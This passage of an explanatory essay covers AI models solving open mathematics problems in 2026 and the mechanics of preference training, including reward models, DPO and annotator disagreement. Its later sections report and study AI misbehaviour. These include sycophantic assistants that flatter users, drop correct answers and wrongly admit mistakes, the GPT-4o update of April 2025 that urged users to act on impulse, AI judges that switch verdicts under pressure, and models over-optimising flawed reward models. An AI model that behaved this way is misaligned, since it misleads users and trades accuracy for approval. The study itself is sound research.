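The advantage grows slowly. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, the fraction log log n / √log n is about 0.90 for a billion switches, so the exponent is 0.90n instead of n. The fraction falls to 0.13 only when n reaches 2^10,000. The constants make the algorithm even less practical. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version does only exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The discovery is about what is possible in principle. It removes an assumption that, by Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers relied on, either directly or in a stronger form.

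"No human input" means that nobody steered the search. The model still learned from mathematics that people had written, and Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including some on tensor networks and on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Two companies' models also reached the same bound on the same day, which suggests that the ideas needed for it were already available by October 2026, as they are when people make simultaneous discoveries.

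The result counts against the simple view that models repeat the balance of opinion in their training text. Hundreds of papers took the hypothesis as a premise, so a model that weighed statements only by how often people make them would probably have accepted it. The same applies to Erdős's distance conjecture, to which a counterexample was found in May 2026, and to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which Alpöge disproved that July. Most mathematicians had believed both conjectures, according to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026).

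### How many attempts failed

A company can make a model look better than it is by publishing only its successes. This was a fair concern in August 2026, when OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems by its Astra model. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as saying the tokens cost roughly $2,000, which covered only the tokens used to find these ten solutions. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1 to 5 per cent of the problems OpenAI tried. It suggested the FrontierMath collection of open problems as a clearer measure. AI systems had then solved 3 of its 50 problems.

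According to the October release, the model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9 per cent, and fully solved about 6 per cent. OpenAI had reported 45 per cent in an earlier announcement, so the rate depends heavily on which problems are included. The model still failed on most open problems, as people do. A low success rate does little harm when a computer can check the answers, since failed attempts use only computing time. But it makes any one result picked from the release weak evidence of how the model would do on the next problem.

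An increase in output would not settle the question either. *How much has discovery accelerated? (2026)* notes that submissions to the preprint server arXiv doubled in some areas in less than a year, but says it is difficult to put a value on AI's contribution.

Solutions to open problems are more informative when the problems come from a list that nobody drew up with AI in mind. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Pagel used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems and counted about three solutions a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. Both lists favour well-known problems, but OpenAI did not choose either list to suit its model.

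Selection is an even weaker explanation for the Riemann hypothesis, because it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, observed that it had previously been possible to suspect that the famous problems AI solved were ones that happened to suit it. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s as of July, and around 2035 just before the announcement.

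### Answers that need a laboratory

A proof can settle a mathematical question without observations of the world, but most scientific questions need them. For example, if a language model designs a hundred proteins to attach to a target molecule, and nobody can work out in advance which ones will attach, a laboratory has to make and test them.

Before testing, the designs would be plausible candidates, like those on the frontier that Uzunoglu and colleagues describe. Learning which of them attach would be an empirical discovery, and the model and the experimenters would share credit for it. A model that reasoned perfectly from its training text might propose a larger share of working designs. It would still need laboratory tests where the text and the known laws of chemistry don't determine the answer, or where the calculation would take too long.

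On 25 November the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity, developed over months of work with GPT-6 Astra. No experiment has tested it yet. Pagel includes it among the 13 solutions of 2026, but it differs from the theorems because a theory of gravity can be free of contradictions and still be wrong about the universe.

### Old methods in new places

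There is good evidence that models often solve mathematical problems with methods people already had, and this is the most common argument against their originality. In Proofs and Prompts, Roman Sauer described a favourite trick of his own, which replaces a curved space with an object from the study of long-run averages. He had used it in one paper, and another mathematician had extended the work in a second. Both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, two problems that Sauer said "could not be farther apart". He was stunned by the solutions and called them "deeply creative".

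Work on fluids shows the same pattern. In September 2026 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI to prove that the equations for several kinds of fluid can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) explained that they extended an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, which had needed a rougher force. The approach repeatedly adds small, rapid waves to an existing solution, and the slower motion amplifies each wave until it takes over. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with friction, can break down without an outside force. They built an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one lies close to it, a strategy Tao describes as one of the expected paths.

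The fluid results are consequences of existing knowledge that experts could see in outline but nobody had worked out. The hard part was carrying out the plan, and a model that can do that has contributed something substantial, though not a new idea of what to try. Sauer's examples are different because nobody expected the trick to work in those places. Finding that it does is itself a discovery, and the kind of connection Patel had asked for. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, goes further and credits all 372 papers with "clever new ideas".

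Sauer himself repeats the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they reuse, so the objection would also apply to most human mathematics. It is stronger if limited to the top grade, because none of these results has yet given mathematicians a new concept that they now use as they do negative numbers. But the results of 2026 are months old at most, and concepts usually take longer than that to prove useful.

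Models have also begun to build on work that no person produced. OpenAI's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem depends on two other new results from the same release, and four other papers in the release cite the zero-free strip. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz summarises it, starts with a determinant related to Stepanov's method that OpenAI had announced on 6 October. Six weeks later, another company's model used some of this material in a proof. The argument that everything a model knows was once in human text does not fit such a case well, although the chain of results ultimately goes back to human mathematics.

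### Questions that people asked

All the theorems described so far answer questions that people had posed. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, Impagliazzo and Paturi stated theirs in 1999, and OpenAI gave its model a list of about 4,000 problems. Posing a good question can be harder than answering it. Mathematicians use conjectures to decide where to look, and often whether a technique is worth developing.

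This limits what the evidence shows about AI systems' ability to choose questions, but an answer can be new knowledge even when someone else posed the question. Grigori Perelman produced new knowledge in 2003 by proving a conjecture that Henri Poincaré had stated. Working on a large problem also involves finding smaller questions. Pagel describes AI systems that propose a strategy, break it into smaller claims, try to prove each one and abandon dead ends, with some agents supervising others.

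How much people guide that process varies. In an article that Torres summarises, the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance on the Riemann hypothesis with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was settled without guidance, so more famous problems don't always need more human help. In all these cases, people decided which answers would be worth having.

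Some mathematicians object that nobody consulted them. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, stating that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replied by imagining G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had wanted all those strange identities. The reply is apt about the value of the theorems, but it doesn't address the worry about what happens to a field when researchers have answers before they understand them.

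### Proofs that nobody has read

In September 2026, before the November results on fluids, Tao (2026) illustrated that worry with the Navier–Stokes problem. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their fluid simulations work, so a theorem about when the equations break down would not change much for them. The problem is valuable mainly for what mathematicians would learn by solving it. Tao feared that a solution written mostly by AI could arrive in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

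Several 2026 results are in a form that is hard to learn from. Nobody has read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, and a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long. Pagel expects the code to contain new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are. Novaknown quotes the mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt as saying that nobody understands the papers on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

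A Lean proof doesn't always help a reader either. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September does not correspond to the written one, so the computer had confirmed a theorem but not the explanation that people would read.

Whether this counts against calling the result new knowledge depends on what one wants to know. People now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. In one sense that changed little, because computers had already confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros and almost nobody doubted it. But mathematicians had spent a century proving theorems that assume the hypothesis, and those theorems now hold without that assumption, even though nobody yet understands why the hypothesis is true. The reasons are a separate piece of knowledge, which is in some sense already in the code.

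The gap may close faster than the size of the proof suggests. On 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten Lean proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. They also posted a more readable version of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, used Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide to the proof in the language of classical number theory. By 22 November it had 265 pages. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates, and reduces the inequality to thirteen statements in classical terms. The guide proves none of the thirteen outright, so readers can follow the structure of the argument but still have to rely on the Lean code for its central part.

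## What a model learns from human preferences

Developers use preference feedback for requests where no program can check which answer is better, such as writing a condolence letter, as opposed to writing a proof that a proof checker can verify. Preference feedback also counteracts a model's tendency to repeat common errors in its training text. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not repeat it in half of its answers on the subject.

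### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually fit a reward model's scores, written r, with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is the pretraining loss applied to a person's choice instead of the next token.

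Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a question would change nothing. A high score therefore means only that an answer is better than other answers to the same question. If annotators saw only wrong answers, the most appealing one gets the highest score. The formula also treats disagreement as chance, not as a result of people wanting different things. When two answers' scores differ by 1, two people judging independently would agree only 61 per cent of the time (0.73² + 0.27²).

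### Reweighting the model's own answers

Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The reference is usually the base model after supervised fine-tuning. Training maximises

average score − β × KL(new model, reference model).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model has drifted from the reference model. It is the average of log(new probability ÷ reference probability) over the answers that the new model writes, so it is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could move towards unusual answers, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable, and could end up giving much the same answer every time.

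This objective has an exact solution:

new probability = reference probability × exp(r/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to a question add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives one answer 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, and the second scores 1 point higher. With β = 0.5, the weight of the second answer grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, from 0.1 to 0.74. Its new probability is 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.9), or about 45 per cent. With β = 0.2, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, and the probability rises to 94 per cent.

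The solution also explains why DPO needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the score in terms of the two probabilities:

r = β log(new probability ÷ reference probability) + β log Z.

Z is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. Developers can then train the language model directly on the comparisons.

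In this ideal solution, feedback only reweights the answers the reference model can already produce. An answer with zero probability stays at zero, and two answers with equal scores keep the same ratio of probabilities. This limit rules out little, because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, including texts that nobody has written. With β = 0.2, an answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance would become as likely as a near-certain one if it scored about 5.5 higher.

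In practice, reinforcement learning would never find that answer, because the reward model can only score answers that the model in training writes within the number of attempts developers can afford. Real training also departs from the ideal solution, since any change to the weights affects many answers at once. DPO can go a little further by using other models' answers, as in Olmo 3's training, because the model in training might never have written those answers itself.

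### Is alignment superficial?

If later training mostly reweights existing answers, a small amount of it might be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 requests with good answers, and used no preference feedback.

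Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of other models from April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the figure was 65 per cent. A thousand examples had produced a good assistant, although GPT-4 still gave the better answer in most cases.

Readers' preferences are a poor test of ability, however. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) used benchmarks with objective answers and found that the scores of several Llama and Mistral models kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, following a power law. Suitable training also made models better at using new knowledge in questions that take several steps. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that changing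 only a model's final layer was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but fell short in mathematics and on factual questions.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* gives the most precise version of the hypothesis. It measures how long a program must be to raise a pretrained model to a given score. On a test of school mathematics, none of three pretrained models solved more than 29.6 per cent of the problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2 per cent. Programs that short are mostly compressed prompts with a few examples, and they cannot contain much mathematics, so the ability must have come from pretraining.

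Higher scores required far more information. For the smaller model SmolLM3, performance on the same test levelled off at 58.4 per cent, and only with programs of about 6 gigabytes. The best score rose to 82.8 per cent when starting from the version that had gone through all the later training stages. Some of that gain may come from practice on the test's own training problems, which the later training included.

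The hypothesis therefore describes tone, format and refusals fairly well, but does not hold for all training after pretraining. Much of the evidence against it comes from supervised fine-tuning and from mixtures of methods, including verifiable rewards, so that evidence does not show that preference comparisons in particular add new abilities.

### Who compares the answers

Many preference judgements come from a very small pool of annotators, sometimes inside the company building the model, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). One larger project drew on more than 13,000 volunteers writing in 35 languages, but half of the data was in English. Meta recruited 15,000 people in five countries for another.

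Annotators often disagree, and the rate depends on the material. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, while Zhou and colleagues found 82 per cent agreement among crowd workers, counting half a point when only one of two workers declared a tie. For HH-RLHF, a public set of about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic, researchers and annotators agreed about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

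Annotators' carelessness explains only part of their disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traced disagreement on more than 30 per cent of examples to systematic causes. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that different pools of annotators disagree widely on individual items even when a short ranking of models does not show it.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected the most detailed evidence on how preferences differ between people. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. All the participants spoke English, and white, Western and educated people were overrepresented. Even so, the ranking of models differed between groups. One version of Llama fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven among those from Africa. The ranking also depended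 on the topic. The model zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not when people could choose any topic.

### What an average hides

Suppose 60 per cent of people always prefer a brief answer and 40 per cent always prefer a detailed one. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would fit the same gap if everyone were nearly indifferent and picked the brief answer 60 per cent of the time, so the scores don't show whether people disagree with each other or have only weak preferences.

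Training can then turn a modest majority among annotators into near-uniform behaviour in the model. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the brief one 60 per cent of the time at β = 1, 69 per cent at β = 0.5 and 98 per cent at β = 0.1. Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, points out that a single score also merges people's reasons, so an answer can lose points for being false or for being badly formatted.

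Kirk and colleagues simulated what happens when some people choose a model for everyone. They drew groups from the PRISM participants, let each group pick its favourite model and measured how well the choice suited others. In the United States, groups of 100 white people tended to pick models with higher average approval across the whole population than groups of 100 representative people did. But non-white participants were worse off despite the higher average. People chose even the most popular model at most 45 per cent of the time when they saw it next to three others.

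*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concludes from such problems that developers should train models on each user's own preferences. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by inviting 530 of the participants back after two years. The researchers had trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on everyone's pooled ratings, and another that also learned a small adjustment for each person. Participants compared these two versions, the original Llama, and a version that had only a description of the user in its prompt, without knowing which was which.

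On first responses, participants chose the personalised version 31.8 per cent of the time, the pooled version 28.5 per cent and the original 22.0 per cent. After longer conversations, they rated the personalised version only about 1.5 points out of 100 above the pooled one. Averaging across people apparently served these participants almost as well as personalisation, although the personalised version had only about 46 ratings from each person to learn from. Participants also tended to prefer longer responses. Every extra 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, and the pooled version's advantage shrank considerably once the researchers controlled for length.

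### Choice blindness

Annotators may also be only loosely aware of their own choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) adapted a psychological experiment in which people pick one of two faces, then are shown the other and asked to explain their choice. Most don't notice the switch, a failure known as choice blindness.

Wu asked 50 people to each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers from the HH-RLHF dataset. For four of each person's pairs, the page that asked for a justification showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report the switch in 91 per cent of these 200 cases, though their written justifications were more mixed.

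| What the justification contained | Share of 200 switched cases |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 9% |
| Details from the answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Details from the switched answer | 21% |
| General praise that would fit either answer | 35.5% |

The 91 per cent figure is easy to overinterpret, because only about a fifth of the justifications adopted the switched answer and more than a third still reflected the original choice. The page also showed one answer at a time, so people had to rely on memory. In ordinary annotation, nobody switches the answers after the click, so choice blindness does not by itself put wrong labels into the data. The experiment shows that a person's explanation is weak evidence of why they chose an answer, and suggests that many choices reflect slight preferences. Wu's participants also agreed with the existing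 HH-RLHF labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, which is more direct evidence about the labels.

Wu tested the effect of bad labels by deliberately reversing some and training two small reward models on the results. With 10 per cent of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on clean comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, or 33 per cent for the larger one. Errors on close calls, where people are most likely to err, did the most damage. Reversing the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

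### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model can give misleading scores even when the labels it was trained on are perfectly consistent. Picking the highest-scoring answer out of many finds good answers, but also answers that the reward model overrates. The harder developers optimise the score, the more overrated answers they get. This is called over-optimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

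Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the larger model's score rose and then fell.

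When the system simply picks the best of n answers, the true gain follows

gain = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve but drifted much further from the original model for the same gain.

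Random scoring errors alone would not produce the fall. If errors are unrelated to quality and vary as much as quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is really about 1 point better. True quality then rises more slowly than the score, but it doesn't fall. The fall must have another cause, such as errors that get worse as answers become less like those in the training comparisons. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited the drift but did not improve the true score for a given amount of drift, although Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings.

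Later work found the same problem in newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that DPO and its relatives also over-optimise, although they have no separate reward model to exploit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much more data would help. In their theory, the achievable gain grows in proportion to

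√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. More drift stops paying once K exceeds roughly log M. Extra comparisons raise the ceiling very slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gains fitted the formula closely. A plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest proxy almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but the results clearly rule out gains that grow in proportion to the data. The pattern also held when they added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels, which suggests that it would hold despite careless labelling. The result is weaker evidence about cases where people want different things, because both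 this experiment and the one from 2022 assumed a single true standard.

### Judges that follow written principles

Developers can also have a language model compare the answers, following principles that people have written. Anthropic used this method, which it calls Constitutional AI, for an early version of Claude. A principle might be to prefer the answer that is less likely to help someone hurt others. The judge model picks one answer from each pair, and its choices replace the annotators'. The formulas stay the same, so over-optimisation is still possible.

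The standard becomes easier to inspect, since anyone with access to the principles can read them. But the judge still has to interpret them. It has to decide, for example, what counts as hurting someone, and it learned to do that from human text and often from earlier human feedback. People also still choose the judge, write its instructions and usually supply at least some of the questions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes the result as a shift of power away from the people who contribute data and toward the judge and those who prompt it.

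Training can require very little direct human labour. *ALMA* (2024) used about 5,000 example answers and 4,000 judgements, and generated the rest of its training data with the model itself. The resulting model performed nearly as well as Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, which was trained on far more human annotation.

AI judges reproduce average human preferences better than individual ones. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o played the part of each participant, using their demographic details and their statements of what they valued. Across all participants, its rankings of the four models matched the human rankings almost perfectly. But when it read a participant's conversations, it identified that person's favourite model only 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024,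 and newer models may do better.

Wu also tested 15 AI judges for choice blindness by telling each that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. Nine accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 per cent of cases, and the other six in 4 to 33 per cent. When their first reply contained only a choice and no reasons, four accepted it significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Pressure had a much stronger effect. When told that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the judges typically switched about 91 per cent of the time, a form of sycophancy. Developers can avoid most of these effects by collecting each verdict once, without follow-up conversation.

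It is less clear whether written principles capture what people want. When participants in PRISM-X saw the statements they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92 per cent said the statements still reflected their preferences. The statements therefore seem more stable than people's choices between answers. However, in the original PRISM study, what people called important in a survey was only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers. A judge that follows stated principles may therefore be more consistent than annotators, but it would sometimes reject answers that the people who stated those principles would have picked.

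## How preference training changes behaviour

People who compare two answers reward whatever makes one more appealing, and accuracy is only part of an answer's appeal. This may be why chatbots tend to agree with the user, can sound convincing when they are wrong, and often give similar answers to open questions.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They often backed down from a correct answer when the user questioned it and asked if they were sure, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Even when the user only tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy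 fell by up to 27 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then used the labels to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also chose truthful answers more often.

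Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model for Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. This comparison favoured the agreeing answer, which a similar reward model had picked as the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained the error, it usually scored higher, but the agreeing answer still won 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

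Preference feedback is not the only source of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so some of its sycophancy came from pretraining text or fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with a reward model then made it more likely to give biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes. But using the same reward model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier model reduced two of the three measures of sycophancy.

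### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when each of these happens. They start from the exact solution for RLHF, in which training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Suppose a user states a false belief, and every possible answer either agrees with it or corrects it. Their theorem is that training makes agreement more common exactly when

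average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers > average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers,

with both averages weighted by the reference model's probabilities. The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, especially when β is small and the model is free to drift. Agreement therefore grows when agreeing answers are over-represented among the answers with the highest scores, even if their average score is low.

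For example, suppose the reference model agrees with the false belief 30 per cent of the time. Every correction scores 1. Nine-tenths of the agreeing answers are clumsy and score 0, while the other tenth are charming and score 3, so agreeing answers average 0.3.

| β | Average of exp(r/β), agreeing | Average of exp(r/β), correcting | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 26% |
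| 1 | 2.91 | 2.72 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 41.2 | 7.4 | 71% |

Light training reduces agreement slightly, but heavy training with the same scores more than doubles it. A developer who looked only at the early results would conclude that this reward model discourages flattery. The effect also depends on how unsure the model was initially. If it had agreed in only 0.1 per cent of answers, the same scores at β = 0.5 would raise agreement to 0.6 per cent.

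The scores come from people's comparisons, and only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can favour one group over the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the groups' average scores equals the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. Light training makes agreement more common if this average is above zero. Agreement can win most comparisons even when the average is below zero. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to each of nine corrections 60 per cent of the time, but prefer a tenth, excellent correction to it 99 per cent of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54 per cent of these comparisons, but its score is about 0.1 below the corrections' average.

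Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because the raters share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suggest that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when users rate the answers to their own questions. They therefore expect training on these ratings to produce more sycophantic models than training on independent raters' judgements, but they have not tested this.

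The researchers tested the link between reward scores and behaviour. For each question with a false belief, they instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers also sampled ordinary answers and picked the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, agreement increased on those questions and decreased on the others. The reward models scored correction higher on most questions, though the shares might differ for answers written without instructions to agree or correct.

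Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is

β × log(agreeing average ÷ correcting average),

or zero if that is negative. In the last row of the table it comes to 0.5 × log(41.2/7.4), or about 0.86 points, which brings agreement back to 30 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the changes that stop training from adding agreement, this one departs least from the normally trained model, as measured by KL divergence. It does not remove the sycophancy that the reference model already had. It also requires a way to recognise false beliefs and detect agreement with them, and a model could learn to exploit a flawed detector just as it exploits a flawed reward model. The researchers did not train a model this way, but they cite work from 2024 by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by using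 a similar penalty to select answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A few days earlier, it wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

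OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its checks before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it does not separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the effects of the other changes. But it fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do. It also suggests that the balance between reward signals matters more than whether developers use human feedback.

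### Agreement that is deserved

Many tests of sycophancy count how often a model agrees, although agreeing with a user who is right is good behaviour. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), therefore measures inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. A language model graded the answers, taking into account whether each claim was valid, and agreed with most human judges on 92 per cent of 299 examples.

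They used this method to look for a preference for agreement in three datasets of human comparisons. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who compared the answers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
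| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers in the role of user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak overall, and much of it occurs where the user is right. This counts against the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they like flattery, although a reward model could still learn a general preference for agreement from cases where the user is right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people ask their own questions and then vote on the answers. Shapira and colleagues would expect the large figure for invalid moral claims there, although the datasets differ in many other ways. The Meta researchers examined the comparisons but did not train models on them.

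Written principles can encourage flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement, and had Claude Opus write scoring guides for them. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time when the guides emphasised these values, compared with 36.9 per cent when they emphasised the opposite values. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the result shows that a badly written guide can increase flattery, but not that AI feedback usually does.

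Putting a one-paragraph description of the user before the question had the largest effect in the study, although it involved no training. It raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different person made little difference, so the increase is a drawback of personalisation.

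When given no description of the user, the 14 models agreed inappropriately at rates ranging from 0.2 to 47.9 per cent, with some Claude models near the bottom of that range. Developers can evidently train an assistant that is rarely sycophantic, at least on this test.

However, the test used synthetic users, and the earlier experiments relied on scripted prompts. Batzner and colleagues raised this problem in a 2025 paper subtitled *the missing human-in-the-loop*. Such tests cannot show how often people encounter sycophancy in ordinary use, or how much it affects them. Asking users whether they like a model would not be enough either, since users who tried the GPT-4o update liked it.

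### Convincing people of wrong answers

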